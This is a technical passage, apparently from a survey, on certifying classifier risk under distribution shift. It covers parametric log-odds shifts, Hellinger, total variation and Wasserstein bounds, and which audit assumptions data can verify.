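An auditor can specify how the probability of C given F may change, instead of setting a minimum subpopulation size. Thams and colleagues do this for test ordering by adding a number, s, to the log-odds of a test. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If 27% of healthy patients are tested, the log-odds are −1, and adding 1 raises them to 0, or a testing rate of 50%. The same shift raises the rate for sick patients from 73% to 88%. An auditor who thinks the two groups might change differently can use a separate shift for each. Each choice of shifts defines one distribution, and the admissible family consists of all the distributions whose shifts fall within limits the auditor sets.

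Log-odds make shifts in rare and common events more comparable. Adding 10 percentage points raises a probability of 60% modestly, to 70%, but makes an event with a probability of 0.01% a thousand times as common. The log-odds shift that raises 60% to 70% raises 0.01% only to about 0.016%. Auditors who find the scale awkward can specify the overall testing rate instead, such as a fall from 20% to 15%. Thams and colleagues prove that each achievable overall rate corresponds to exactly one uniform shift in the log-odds.

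The method also works for several variables at once, such as test ordering and patient age. It requires each changeable variable, given its fixed variables, to follow a distribution from an exponential family. Variables with a few categories always meet this requirement, but for continuous variables the auditor has to assume a form, such as a normal or gamma distribution. The auditor does not need a model of the dependent variables, which is a great advantage when they include images.

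### Estimating the risk after a shift

Reweighting the audit data is one way to estimate the risk after a given shift. The risk is E[wℓ], where the weight w is the new probability of a case's C given its F, divided by the old probability. In the laboratory example with s = 1, a tested healthy patient has a weight of 0.50/0.27, or about 1.9, and an untested sick patient has 0.12/0.27, or about 0.4. The error rate rises from 25.2% to 26.2%. Reweighting works well here because no weight can exceed 1/0.27, or 3.7, however large the shift.

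For continuous variables, the weights have no such ceiling. Suppose X follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean moves from 0 to s. The weight is then exp(sX − s²/2). When s is 3, values typical after the shift are very rare in the source, so a few cases carry almost all the weight. The average squared weight is exp(s²), and by a common rule of thumb, a weighted sample of n cases is equivalent to n/exp(s²) unweighted cases. At s = 3, a sample of 10,000 is equivalent to about one. When several variables shift, their weights multiply, so the product can be large even if every variable is binary.

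For small shifts, Thams and colleagues avoid weights by approximating the risk with a quadratic function:

R(s) ≈ R(P) + sᵀG + ½ sᵀHs.

Here s may be a list of shifts. The gradient, G, measures how fast the risk starts to change as each shift moves away from zero, and the Hessian, H, measures how that rate itself changes. For a single binary variable with the same shift for everyone, they are

G = E[cov(ℓ, C | F)] and H = E[cov(ℓ, (C − E[C | F])² | F)].

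G is thus the average covariance between the loss and test ordering among patients with the same disease status. To estimate it, the auditor fits one model that predicts the loss from F and another that predicts C from F, then multiplies the two prediction errors for each case and averages the products. The estimate of H uses the same two models.

For large shifts, the variance of the approximation grows as s⁴, much more slowly than exponential growth. Thams and colleagues calculate both variances for the normal example, using X itself as an artificial loss. At s = 3, the variance is about 300,000/n for reweighting and 350/n for the quadratic approximation.

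In the laboratory example, G is −0.024 and H is 0.074, which gives these results:

| Shift (s) | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | True error | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 27% | 39.1% | 44.7% |
| −1 | 12% | 50% | 30.8% | 31.3% |
| 0 | 27% | 73% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| +1 | 50% | 88% | 26.2% | 26.5% |
| +2 | 73% | 95% | 30.8% | 35.2% |

The approximation correctly identifies −2 as the worst shift in this range, but overstates its error rate by more than 5 points. Thams and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of discrepancy. For a single shift it is

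|R(s) − approximation| ≤ ½ s² × maximum over t from 0 to 1 of |H(ts) − H(0)|,

where H(ts) is the curvature part of the way to the shifted distribution. The approximation is therefore good when the curvature stays nearly constant. At s = 1 in the example, the bound is 1.8 percentage points and the actual discrepancy is 0.3. The bound is proven, but it depends on curvature away from the source, which the auditor has not measured, and it leaves out sampling error. The quadratic method on its own therefore yields a worst-case estimate and not a certificate.

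The quadratic form also makes the worst shift easier to find. If the auditor limits the overall size of the shift, √(s₁² + s₂² + …), to λ, known algorithms can maximise the quadratic efficiently, even with many parameters. The reweighted risk can have many local peaks, and no efficient general method exists for maximising it.

### Implausible shifts and missing ones

Thams and colleagues developed parametric families partly because α, the minimum subpopulation size, gives an auditor little control over the kind of change. In the laboratory example, half of the worst-case subpopulation is healthy and half is sick. For any α below 27%, every healthy patient in it is tested and no sick patient is, and the classifier is right about 16% of the time. No hospital would test this way, yet an α of 20% might have seemed reasonable. The worst case is still odd at α = 50%, where doctors test 54% of healthy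 patients and only 46% of sick ones.

With a parametric family, the auditor can show the worst shift to medical experts and rule out changes that they find unrealistic. Thams and colleagues illustrate this in three rounds:

| Permitted change in testing | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Every healthy patient tested, no sick patient tested | 16% |
| Shifts for sick and healthy patients differ by at most 1 | Nobody tested | 50% |
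| Same shift for everyone, with overall testing down by at most 20 points | Less testing in both groups | 69% |

The last figure is not far below the original 75%. However, each round made the classifier look safer, so an auditor who narrows the family after seeing the results needs good medical reasons.

Limits on the size of the shift can also affect which model looks best. In a related simulation, Thams and colleagues compared a model that used all the inputs with one that used only age and so was unaffected by test ordering. For log-odds shifts of up to 1.5 in either direction, the full model had the lower worst-case loss. The age-only model was better only if testing fell a great deal.

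However, a parametric audit misses any change that nobody specified. For example, an audit of a uniform shift in testing does not cover a hospital that stops testing only its older patients. A conditional subpopulation audit could cover that change if age were among the fixed variables, because h may depend on F in any way. Neither audit covers a change in the dependent variables. If a new laboratory's readings were all two standard deviations too low, the classifier's accuracy would fall to about 60%, below the supposed worst case of 69%, even with no change in test ordering. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst-case figure can be misleadingly optimistic if the specified shifts leave out important changes. They regard the two approaches as complementary.

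### A test on generated faces

Thams and colleagues tested their search for the worst shift on artificial images, so that they could generate data from any shifted distribution and measure the true accuracy there. They trained an image generator on photographs of celebrities to produce faces with chosen attributes, such as baldness or glasses, and then trained a classifier to predict gender from the generated images. Eight attributes could shift, and most of the shifts could differ with a person's age, gender or other attributes, which gave 31 shift parameters. They set λ to 2 and ran the search on 100 separate validation samples.

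The classifier's accuracy averaged 91.2% before any shift and 87.4% after the shifts that the quadratic method found. The method's own estimate was slightly too low, at 86.3%. Searching by maximising the reweighted risk instead produced milder shifts, with a true accuracy of 88.9%, and a less accurate estimate of 82.1%. The researchers suggest that this search overfits, meaning that it tends to select shifts that look harmful only because of chance errors in the sample. The quadratic search found the more harmful shift in 96% of runs and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for the reweighting search.

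The shifts also indicated what the classifier relied on. In a typical run, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. The researchers tried 400 random shifts of the same size, and all did less harm.

Both methods became less reliable as the permitted shift grew:

| Limit on shift (λ) | Quadratic search: true accuracy | Quadratic estimate | Reweighted estimate of the same shift | Reweighting search: true accuracy | Its estimate |
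|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

The most accurate estimates came from finding the shift with the quadratic and then evaluating it by reweighting, which was within about 2.5 points of the true accuracy at every size tested. The test conditions were favourable, because the auditor knew every relevant attribute and the faces were generated so that those with given attributes looked the same before and after the shift. Even so, the combination could miss the worst shift. At λ = 10 it put the worst-case error at 37.5% on average, while the reweighting search had found shifts with a true error of 40.4%.

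## How can a bound cover every distribution within a given distance?

An auditor can cover changes that nobody thought to specify by choosing a measure of distance between distributions and including every distribution within a radius ρ of the source. This family includes covariate shift, label shift and outcome shift, alone or combined, as long as the total change stays within ρ. An auditor cannot check all these distributions one by one, so researchers prove inequalities that hold for all of them.

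### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is also the smallest share of probability that must move to turn P into Q. A classification error is an event, so if the distance is at most 0.1, the error rates under P and Q differ by at most 10 percentage points. A classifier with a 10% error rate on the source distribution therefore has an error rate of at most 20% on any distribution within that distance. More generally, for a loss between 0 and M, the risk rises by at most Mρ within distance ρ. This inequality appears in *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (2026), a paper on financial risk.

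*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the exact worst-case risk over this family:

(1 − ρ) × (average of the highest (1 − ρ)-share of losses) + ρM.

The worst distribution replaces the cases with the lowest losses, up to a share ρ, with cases that have the maximum loss. In the running example, it replaces correctly classified cases that make up 10% of the distribution with misclassified ones, which brings the error rate to exactly 20%. The auditor therefore cannot improve the simple bound for classification error without narrowing the family of distributions.

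The bound can still be far above the risk after a particular shift. Making the four groups equally common moves 35% of the probability, so the bound is 10% + 35% = 45%, but the error rate only rises from 10% to 20%. The bound allows for every moved case to go from a right answer to a wrong one, while here most of the moved probability goes from group A, with 5% error, to groups with 25% or 40%.

### The Hellinger bound

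Weber and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, H, instead. If p and q are the densities of P and Q, then

H² = 1 − c, where c = ∫√(pq).

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. The derivation adapts a technique from quantum chemistry and represents each distribution p by the vector √p, which has length 1 because its square integrates to 1. The inner product of √p and √q is c.

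Let M be the highest possible loss, and let g = M − ℓ. For classification error, g is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let a be the mean of g under P, and V its variance, which is also the variance of the loss. The proof has four steps:

1. Take the vectors √q, √p and g√p. Their Gram matrix, which contains all their inner products, has the rows (1, c, x), (c, 1, a) and (x, a, V + a²). The only entry that depends on the loss under Q is x = ∫g√(pq).
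2. The determinant of a Gram matrix is never negative, so V(1 − c²) − (x − ac)² ≥ 0. It follows that x is at least ac − √(V(1 − c²)).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, x² is at most a times the mean of g under Q. If the lower limit on x is not negative, the mean of g under Q is therefore at least (ac − √(V(1 − c²)))²/a.
4. Replace a with M − R(P), replace c with 1 − ρ², and subtract the result from M to get a limit on the loss.

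The result is a proven bound for every Q within Hellinger distance ρ:

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + 2(1 − ρ²)√(ρ²(2 − ρ²)V) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)[M − R(P) − V/(M − R(P))].

For classification error, M is 1 and V depends only on the error rate, e = R(P). The bound simplifies to

R(Q) ≤ e + 2(1 − ρ²)√(ρ²(2 − ρ²)e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e).

With 10% error and a radius of 0.1, the three terms are 10, 8.4 and 1.6 percentage points, which add up to 20.0%. At a radius of 0.2, they are 10, 16.1 and 6.3 points, which add up to 32.4%. The formula is valid while ρ² is at most 1 − √e, where ρ is the radius and e is the error. With 10% error, the largest valid radius is 0.83, where the bound reaches 100%.

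These figures are exact for the family. A distribution in which errors are twice as common, and correct predictions slightly less common, has an error rate of 20% and lies at a distance of 0.1. The bound for a given radius also depends on which distance is used. If the held-out error is 1%, a radius of 0.1 gives a bound of 5.7% in Hellinger distance and 11% in total variation.

### Why the loss must have a maximum

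The Hellinger bound depends on the classifier only through the mean and variance of its loss, so an auditor can calculate it from a list of right and wrong answers without knowing what produced them. The bound also does not require the loss to change smoothly with the input. *C-RAG* (2024) applies it to language models that look up documents before answering. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) derives another bound that needs no access to a model's internals. That bound covers changes in the mix of clients, such as hospitals or phones, that hold the data.

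The loss needs a known maximum because the family includes distributions with cases that never occur in the source. Such cases can make up 2% of a deployment distribution at a Hellinger radius of 0.1, and 8% at 0.2. Held-out data don't measure the loss on these cases, so the bound must assume it could reach the maximum. Reweighting methods avoid this problem only by excluding new cases from the family. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so a single new kind of case could raise it without limit. Weber and colleagues therefore use the Jensen–Shannon loss, which is bounded.

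The method also gives a lower bound for AUROC if the auditor treats each pair of a positive and a negative case as one observation. When the distributions of positive and negative cases each shift by up to ρ, the distribution of pairs can shift by up to √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)). If ρ is 0.1, the distribution of pairs can shift by up to about 0.14.

### The finite-sample version

To turn the proven bound into a confidence bound, an auditor cannot simply build the family around the sample, because a finite list of cases is at Hellinger distance 1 from every continuous distribution. Weber and colleagues instead put upper limits on the true mean and standard deviation into the proven bound. With n cases, an observed mean m and a sample standard deviation s, the limits are

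mean ≤ m + M√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) and standard deviation ≤ s + M√(2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)).

Both limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases and δ = 5%, they are 11.4% and 0.327. The 95% confidence bound is then 22% at a radius of 0.1 and 35% at a radius of 0.2, compared with 20% and 32% when sampling error is ignored. A simpler method works for classification error, because the error rate determines the variance. The auditor can put the 95% binomial limit of 10.5% into the shorter formula, which gives about 20.6% at a radius of 0.1.

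The combined formula in the main text of Weber and colleagues' paper leaves out part of the margin for the mean. At a radius of zero, the formula gives the observed error rate with no allowance for sampling error. For 2,000 test cases at 99% confidence, the missing part is up to 3.6 percentage points. An auditor should follow the paper's appendix and substitute the two limits separately.

### Why a 20% subpopulation gets a bound of 98%

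The Hellinger bound becomes very high at the distances that subpopulation audits cover. A subpopulation made up of a fixed 20% of source cases, for example, has five times the source density on those cases and zero density elsewhere, so c = 20% × √5 = 0.447 and the distance is √(1 − 0.447), or 0.74. A family that contains every subpopulation of this size needs a radius of 0.74, which gives a bound of 98%. The total variation distance is 0.8, which gives a bound of 90%. Yet the worst 20% subpopulation in the running example has an error rate of only 25%.

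Two differences between the families explain the gap. The subpopulation audit lets only the mix of groups change, and it also limits how common each group can become. Changing one restriction at a time shows the effect of each:

| Limit on the shift | Worst error if only the mix of groups changes | Worst error if anything can change |
|---|---|---|
| Hellinger distance up to 0.1 | 13% | 20% |
| Hellinger distance up to 0.2 | 17% | 32% |
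| No case more than 5 times as common (α = 20%) | 25% | 50% |
| Hellinger distance up to 0.74 | 38% | 98% |

In the middle column, the error rate within each group stays fixed, so the overall error rate cannot exceed group D's 40%. In the right-hand column, the worst distribution can also put extra weight on the errors within every group. Weber and colleagues point out the same gap for label shift and covariate shift. Their certificate covers every shift within the radius, so it is conservative when only one kind of shift can occur.

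The limit on size matters because the Hellinger distance is an average over all cases, so part of the distribution can become far more common if the rest changes less. At a radius of 0.74, errors can become 9.8 times as common, or group D almost 19 times. In a 20% subpopulation, nothing can become more than five times as common. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) treats the two approaches as separate families. One limits the density ratio q/p for every case, and the other limits an f-divergence, such as the squared Hellinger distance.

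A bound is loose if it exceeds the true worst-case risk over its family of distributions, and vacuous if it is no lower than the maximum loss. The 98% figure is close to vacuous but not loose, because a distribution with 98% error exists within the radius. The family is too broad for an auditor who expects only the mix of groups to change, and no valid bound over the same family could be lower.

### Wasserstein bounds

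Total variation and Hellinger distance do not depend on how similar two inputs are. If a new X-ray machine makes every image slightly brighter, no new image may match an old one exactly, and both distances could be 1 even though a doctor would hardly notice the change. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn P into Q. Moving every case by 0.05 gives a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.05, and so does moving 5% of cases by 1.

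Suppose that moving an input by one unit changes the loss by at most L, its Lipschitz constant. Moving a case by a distance d then adds at most Ld to its loss. Averaging over all cases gives

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + Lρ.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* considers one input between 0 and 1, a linear score wx + b and the hinge loss. The constant L is then |w|, so with w = 2 and a radius of 0.05, the average hinge loss can rise by at most 0.1. For a general model, the paper sets L to the product of two constants, one for how fast the loss changes with the model's output and one for how fast the output changes with the input.

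The paper states this bound for covariate shift, but its proof ignores the fact that a case that moves to a new input takes on the label probabilities found there. The error rate of a model that always answers "no pneumonia" rises whenever patients shift towards inputs for which pneumonia is more common. Yet this model has a constant of zero, so the theorem would imply that its error rate can never rise. To repair the bound, an auditor would also need a limit on how fast the label probabilities change with the input.

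*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives a sound version in which changing a label has infinite cost, so every case keeps its label when its input moves. This suits the brighter X-rays because a new machine doesn't change who has pneumonia. Chu centres the family on the observed sample, so the radius must also cover the distance between the sample and the source. With n input variables and N cases, this distance typically shrinks only as N^(−1/n). For 100 variables, halving it takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as much data. If the auditor measures the radius from P itself and chooses it in advance, a confidence bound on R(P) is enough.

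A dual formula gives the exact worst-case risk under conditions set out in the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024). For the ordinary Wasserstein distance it is

minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E[maximum over z of (ℓ(z) − λd(z, Z))] },

where Z is a source case, d(z, Z) is the distance from Z to z, and λ is a price per unit of distance. For each case, the auditor looks for the move that raises the loss most after paying for the distance. At a price of L, no move is worthwhile, and the formula reduces to R(P) + Lρ. Lower prices can give a tighter bound, but the auditor then has to find the most harmful move for every case. A neural network's loss can have many local peaks, so a search may miss the highest one and produce a figure that is too low to be a certificate.

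### Why Wasserstein bounds are difficult for large networks

Classification error has no Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a classifier's answer changes abruptly at the decision boundary, so no classifier that gives more than one answer can satisfy the Lipschitz condition. An arbitrarily small change in the input can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The auditor can instead certify the hinge loss, which is never lower than the 0–1 loss, so an upper bound on its average is also an upper bound on the error rate, though usually a looser one.

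The bound can also be loose because the model's constant is overestimated. Multiplying the constants of the layers takes the least computation, but Brau and colleagues describe the result as typically far too pessimistic. If each of ten layers can double a difference between two inputs, the product is 1,024. A radius of 0.001 would then add more than 1 to the bound, making it uninformative for any loss between 0 and 1. The true constant may be much smaller, because the difference that one layer amplifies most need not be the one that the next layer amplifies most. Standard attention layers, which most language models use, have no finite constant unless their inputs are bounded.

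Calculating the exact constant is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so no known method is fast on every such network. Checking exactly whether a small change can alter one prediction is also hard. According to *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, a verifier that has to consider both states of s units may have to check 2^s combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 units. Faster methods replace each unit with simpler constraints that still allow its true behaviour. The computation they need grows only in proportion to the number of weights, and their bounds remain valid but may be loose.

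Even the exact Lipschitz constant can give a loose bound, because the bound lets the loss keep rising at its steepest rate however far a case moves. Chu instead limits the rise with a concave curve, which can flatten out as the output of a sigmoid unit does near 1. The resulting bound also works for some losses that have no Lipschitz constant. Calculating the exact curve is often impractical for complex networks, so Chu combines simpler curves layer by layer. In a regression experiment on real data, this gave a tighter bound than the Lipschitz constant. Some auditors use the average gradient of the loss instead, but this gives only an estimate of the worst case, which becomes accurate as the radius approaches zero.

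Another option is to build the network from layers that cannot increase distances, so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design. Brau and colleagues describe many such layers. This option requires the auditor to influence how the model is built, whereas the Hellinger bound applies to any finished model.

Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger bound with two Wasserstein bounds on artificial data. The data had two classes, each following a two-dimensional normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the shift moved every case by the same vector, δ. For this shift, the Wasserstein distance is the length of δ, and the Hellinger distance is √(1 − exp(−‖δ‖²/8)). For small networks with the Jensen–Shannon loss, the Hellinger bound was considerably tighter than the Wasserstein bounds. The Wasserstein bounds loosened as the networks grew wider or deeper, while the Hellinger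 bound hardly depended on the architecture.

The two-dimensional setting favoured the Hellinger bound. With 1,000 independent inputs, moving each by a tenth of a standard deviation gives a Hellinger distance of 0.84. For a classifier with 10% held-out error, the bound reaches 100% at a smaller distance than that. The two kinds of certificate also cover different families of distributions, even when their radii are matched to the same moved distribution.

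### Tests on class mixtures and coloured digits

Weber and colleagues calculated Hellinger certificates for several large models, including an image classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. These were the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind at that scale. To compare the certificates with actual errors, they generated 100,000 random class mixtures from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and from Yelp reviews. They removed some or all of the cases in existing classes and added classes that the model had never seen. For each mixture, they used the class frequencies to calculate the Hellinger distance and measured the classifier's error.

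All the errors fell between the certified lower and upper bounds, with a clear gap below the upper bound. The researchers attribute the gap to two things: random mixtures may miss the worst one, and the certificate also covers changes within classes. The running example shows how large the second effect can be. At a radius of 0.1, the worst mix of the four groups has an error rate of 13%, while the certificate is 20%. Random mixes would mostly have error rates below 13%, but 20% would still be the exact worst case for the whole family.

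Random shifts therefore cannot show that a bound is tight, however many the auditor tries. They show only that the worst-case risk is at least as high as the worst error found. An error above the bound would reveal a mistake in the calculation or a failed assumption, but errors below it are compatible with both a tight bound and a loose one. If only the frequencies of existing classes can change, the auditor can calculate the worst mix at each radius from the class error rates, without random search, as in the middle column of the table above.

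The other test used handwritten digits with an artificial colour cue. In the source data, digits from 0 to 4 were green and digits from 5 to 9 were red. The classifier's task was to tell the two ranges apart, and it learned to rely on colour. It made no errors on the source data but failed when the researchers reversed the colours. When they mixed the two datasets in different proportions, the certificate was close to the actual error.

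The bound and the error rate are this close because of how the test was designed. If a share r of the digits have reversed colours, the Hellinger distance is √(1 − √(1 − r)). For a classifier with no errors on the original digits, the bound at that distance is exactly r, before any margin for sampling error. A classifier that relies entirely on colour gets every reversed digit wrong, so its error rate is also r. If the classifier also made errors on the original digits, there would be a gap between its error rate and the bound. With 10% error on the original digits, replacing a tenth of them with reversed ones would raise the error rate to at most 19%, while the bound at that distance is 36%.

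## What must be true for a certificate to hold, and what can data check?

The Hellinger bound makes no assumption about which parts of a distribution change. It still requires a random audit sample, a suitable loss and a large enough radius. Methods that give tighter figures usually assume more:

| Assumption | Methods that need it | What data can show |
|---|---|---|
| The audit cases are a fresh random sample from the source | All | Little; the auditor needs records of how developers chose and used the cases |
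| Deployment has no kinds of case that the source lacks | Subpopulation, conditional and parametric audits | Unlabelled deployment inputs reveal new kinds if the inputs look different |
| The parts that the auditor treats as fixed stay fixed | The same audits, and Wasserstein bounds in which cases keep their labels | Usually nothing without deployment labels |
| The records include the relevant attributes | Subpopulation, conditional and parametric audits | Deployment labels can show that something is missing |
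| The loss measures the harm that matters | All | Data can show how much the choice of loss affects the result |
| The family contains the deployment distribution | All | Unlabelled inputs can show that it does not, but cannot show that it does |

If a certificate has 95% confidence, the remaining 5% covers only bad luck in the choice of audit cases, not the chance that an assumption is false. More source data can make a false assumption more harmful. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) simulates a shift towards harder cases and tests a standard method that ignores shifts and should exceed its risk limit at most 5% of the time. The method exceeded the limit in 5.7% of trials with 10 labelled source cases, and in every trial with 250. Its margin for sampling error was wide enough to absorb the shift with 10 cases, but too narrow with 250 because the margin shrinks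 as cases are added.

### A fresh sample from the source

Nobody should have used the audit cases to train the classifier, choose between classifiers or decide which groups to audit. Suppose developers compare 20 classifiers on the same audit data. Each has a true error rate of 40% in group D, which has 500 cases, and their errors are independent. The lowest observed error rate will be about 36%. If the developers calculate an ordinary 95% upper limit for the classifier with that rate, without correcting for the other 19, the limit will be below the true 40% about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Real classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

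The developers can allow for their choice with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% failure rate among the 20 classifiers and gives each limit a failure rate of 0.25%. *ShiftGuard* applies this correction to 315 rules for accepting predictions, so each limit has a failure rate of about 0.016%. The rules were final before anyone looked at the calibration labels. The study also used a separate set of images for each of five steps, which were training the classifier, selecting the training epoch, building the confidence scores, calculating the limits and running the final test.

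*Available Guardrails* measured how much reusing data to choose between options can inflate estimates. In simulations, a planner estimated what share of requests a system could answer with a certificate under each of eight ways of grouping the requests. When the planner used the same data to build the groupings and choose between them, its estimate for the chosen grouping was too high by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 5 points when it chose using separate data. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because the estimates also contained other approximations.

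This problem also arises when developers repeatedly update a classifier and check each version on the same audit set. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (Tran, 2026) treats a pass on a reused set as an empirical acceptance condition, which is weaker than a certificate from fresh data.

The usual margins also require independent cases. Suppose 10,000 X-rays come from 1,000 patients, ten each, and the classifier is either right on all of a patient's images or wrong on all of them. The sample is then only as informative as 1,000 independent cases, and the margin around a 10% error rate is 1.9 percentage points instead of 0.6. For this reason, Lou and Luo exclude data correlated over space or time from their guarantees. An auditor who has patient identifiers can avoid the problem by sampling one image per patient or calculating the margin from patients instead of images.

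### Kinds of case that the source lacks

An audit that reweights source cases gives no information about cases that never occur in the source. Suppose the error rate on the source is 10%, and 10% of deployment cases come from a new group while the rest have the same mix as the source. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 9% to 19%, depending on the error rate in the new group. Total variation and Hellinger bounds allow for such cases if the shift is within their radius. A Wasserstein bound covers new inputs if they are close enough to source inputs.

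Unlabelled deployment data can reveal some of these cases, such as images from a new scanner or patients older than any in the source. They can also show when the source has too few relevant cases for reweighting. A common measure is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw²,

where w is the weight of each case. If group D grows from 5% to 50% of cases and the other groups shrink in proportion, 10,000 audit cases have an effective size of about 1,900.

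Lou and Luo used a check of this kind when they predicted household wealth from satellite images in countries absent from the calibration data. They kept only the trials in which the new country's images overlapped enough with the calibration images. Their reweighting method exceeded its risk limit in 1.6% of these 747 trials, while a standard method that ignored the shift exceeded it in 26.4%. The check cannot detect new kinds of cases if their recorded inputs look the same as those of old cases.

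### Why unlabelled data cannot rule out outcome shift

A subpopulation audit assumes that the error rate stays fixed among cases with the same core attributes. Unlabelled data cannot confirm this, because it can be identical whether or not the correct labels have changed. In the running example, the classifier's error rate is 10% if nothing changes in deployment. If the correct label changes for a tenth of group A, and the classifier had been right on all of those cases, the error rate rises to 16%, because those cases make up 6% of the population.

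The two deployments have identical inputs, classifier answers and confidence scores. Any calculation from source data and unlabelled deployment data must therefore give the same result for both, however much data the auditor collects. Any ceiling below 16% that the auditor reports will be wrong in the second deployment.

The range of possible error rates depends entirely on how many labels the auditor thinks could have changed. With two classes, the error rate is between 4% and 16% if at most 6% of labels can change, and between 0% and 100% if any number can. A total variation bound with a radius of 0.06 also gives a maximum error rate of 16%, but an auditor could not find that radius by comparing inputs, because the two input distributions are identical.

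A small outcome shift can have a large effect on a subpopulation. If the changed cases all share a recorded attribute, such as a postcode, the true error rate on the worst 20% of cases rises to 51%, but the audit would still report 25%.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for classifiers that return a set of possible labels. For every class, the set should include the correct label at least, say, 90% of the time. The proof compares two deployments with the same inputs. In the second, some inputs that the classifier considers unlikely to belong to a class do belong to it. A rule without deployment labels must treat them alike. To be reliable in the second deployment, it has to include that class for these inputs, which makes its sets needlessly large in the first. The result also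 covers rules that choose their answers partly at random.

Some assumptions about the shift remove the problem. Han and colleagues list covariate shift, label shift and a limit on how much more common any combination of input and label can become. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without new labels commonly assume covariate shift. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) instead assumes that some model performs reasonably well on both distributions, which limits outcome shift. If the 6% of cases in the example keep the same inputs but have the opposite labels, any model's error rates on the two distributions must add up to at least 6%. But the auditor needs deployment labels to check this assumption too.

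Lou and Luo's certificate shows which parts of the uncertainty an auditor can measure. Their method estimates weights from unlabelled deployment inputs, then uses labelled source cases to choose a threshold that should keep the risk below a limit r. With high probability,

deployment risk ≤ r + M(Δ_w Δ_s + Δ_shift + η),

where M is the highest possible loss. The other terms are as follows:

| Term | Meaning | What the auditor can learn about it |
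|---|---|---|
| Δ_w | Average error in the weights | Cannot be measured without the true weights, though a very low effective sample size is a warning |
| Δ_s | How much the risk varies between inputs | Labelled source data give an indication |
| Δ_shift | How much the risk for the same input differs between source and deployment | Nothing without deployment labels |
| η | Margin for sampling error | A formula gives it from the sample size and the weights |

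The first two terms are multiplied together, so errors in the weights do little harm if the risk is similar for all inputs. Nothing offsets Δ_shift in this way. The formula for the deployment risk is proven, but an auditor without deployment labels cannot calculate a number from it without assuming a value for Δ_shift.

A fairly small number of labels can reveal a large outcome shift. About 180 randomly chosen deployment cases give an auditor an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 16%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. More detailed guarantees need more labels. With ten classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 57 deployment labels from every class. If a class has fewer, the procedure must include that class in every set, which is safe but uninformative. Halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels.

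Small shifts are much harder to detect. *Available Guardrails* simulated outcome shifts by turning a fraction of a classifier's confident correct answers into errors. A monitor obtained labels for 5% of requests and checked two signals at 40 points, correcting for repeated testing. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time, so the lack of an alarm was weak evidence that outcomes had not changed. After a 5% shift, recalibrating with new labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the system then answered only 51.7% of requests. After a 10% shift, the system could not certify any rule for answering requests at the required 90% precision.

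### Attributes missing from the records

An auditor can also miss a vulnerable group because nothing in the records distinguishes it from other groups. Suppose the only recorded attribute has one value for groups A and D, with an error rate of 7.7%, and another for groups B and C, with an error rate of 14.3%. An audit at α = 20% would report 14.3%, although the worst 20% of cases by true group have an error rate of 25%.

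A missing attribute can also make a change in the mix of groups look like an outcome shift, as with education in the West Virginia data. Group D makes up 7.7% of the cases that share the first value. If its share rises to 50%, the error rate among those cases increases from 7.7% to 22.5%, even though the distribution of the recorded attribute and the error rates within groups A and D stay the same.

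*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes how common outcome shift is in tabular data to missing variables and hidden common causes. An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. When they added English proficiency to the inputs of their income classifiers, the best model's drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. Accuracy in California hardly changed, so a held-out test there would have given little reason to collect the variable. The researchers call this an illustration, not a rigorous analysis, and they had labelled data from Puerto Rico to guide them.

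The risk also depends on how the deployment data differ from the source data. When Liu and colleagues moved a classifier of taxi trips from New York to Bogotá, accuracy fell by 16.1 points, and outcome shift explained the whole drop. When they applied a 2010 model of public health insurance coverage to 2017 data, accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and outcome shift explained only 13% of the drop. A covariate-shift audit would have suited the second change better, but the researchers needed labels from 2017 to know that.

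### A loss that reflects the harm

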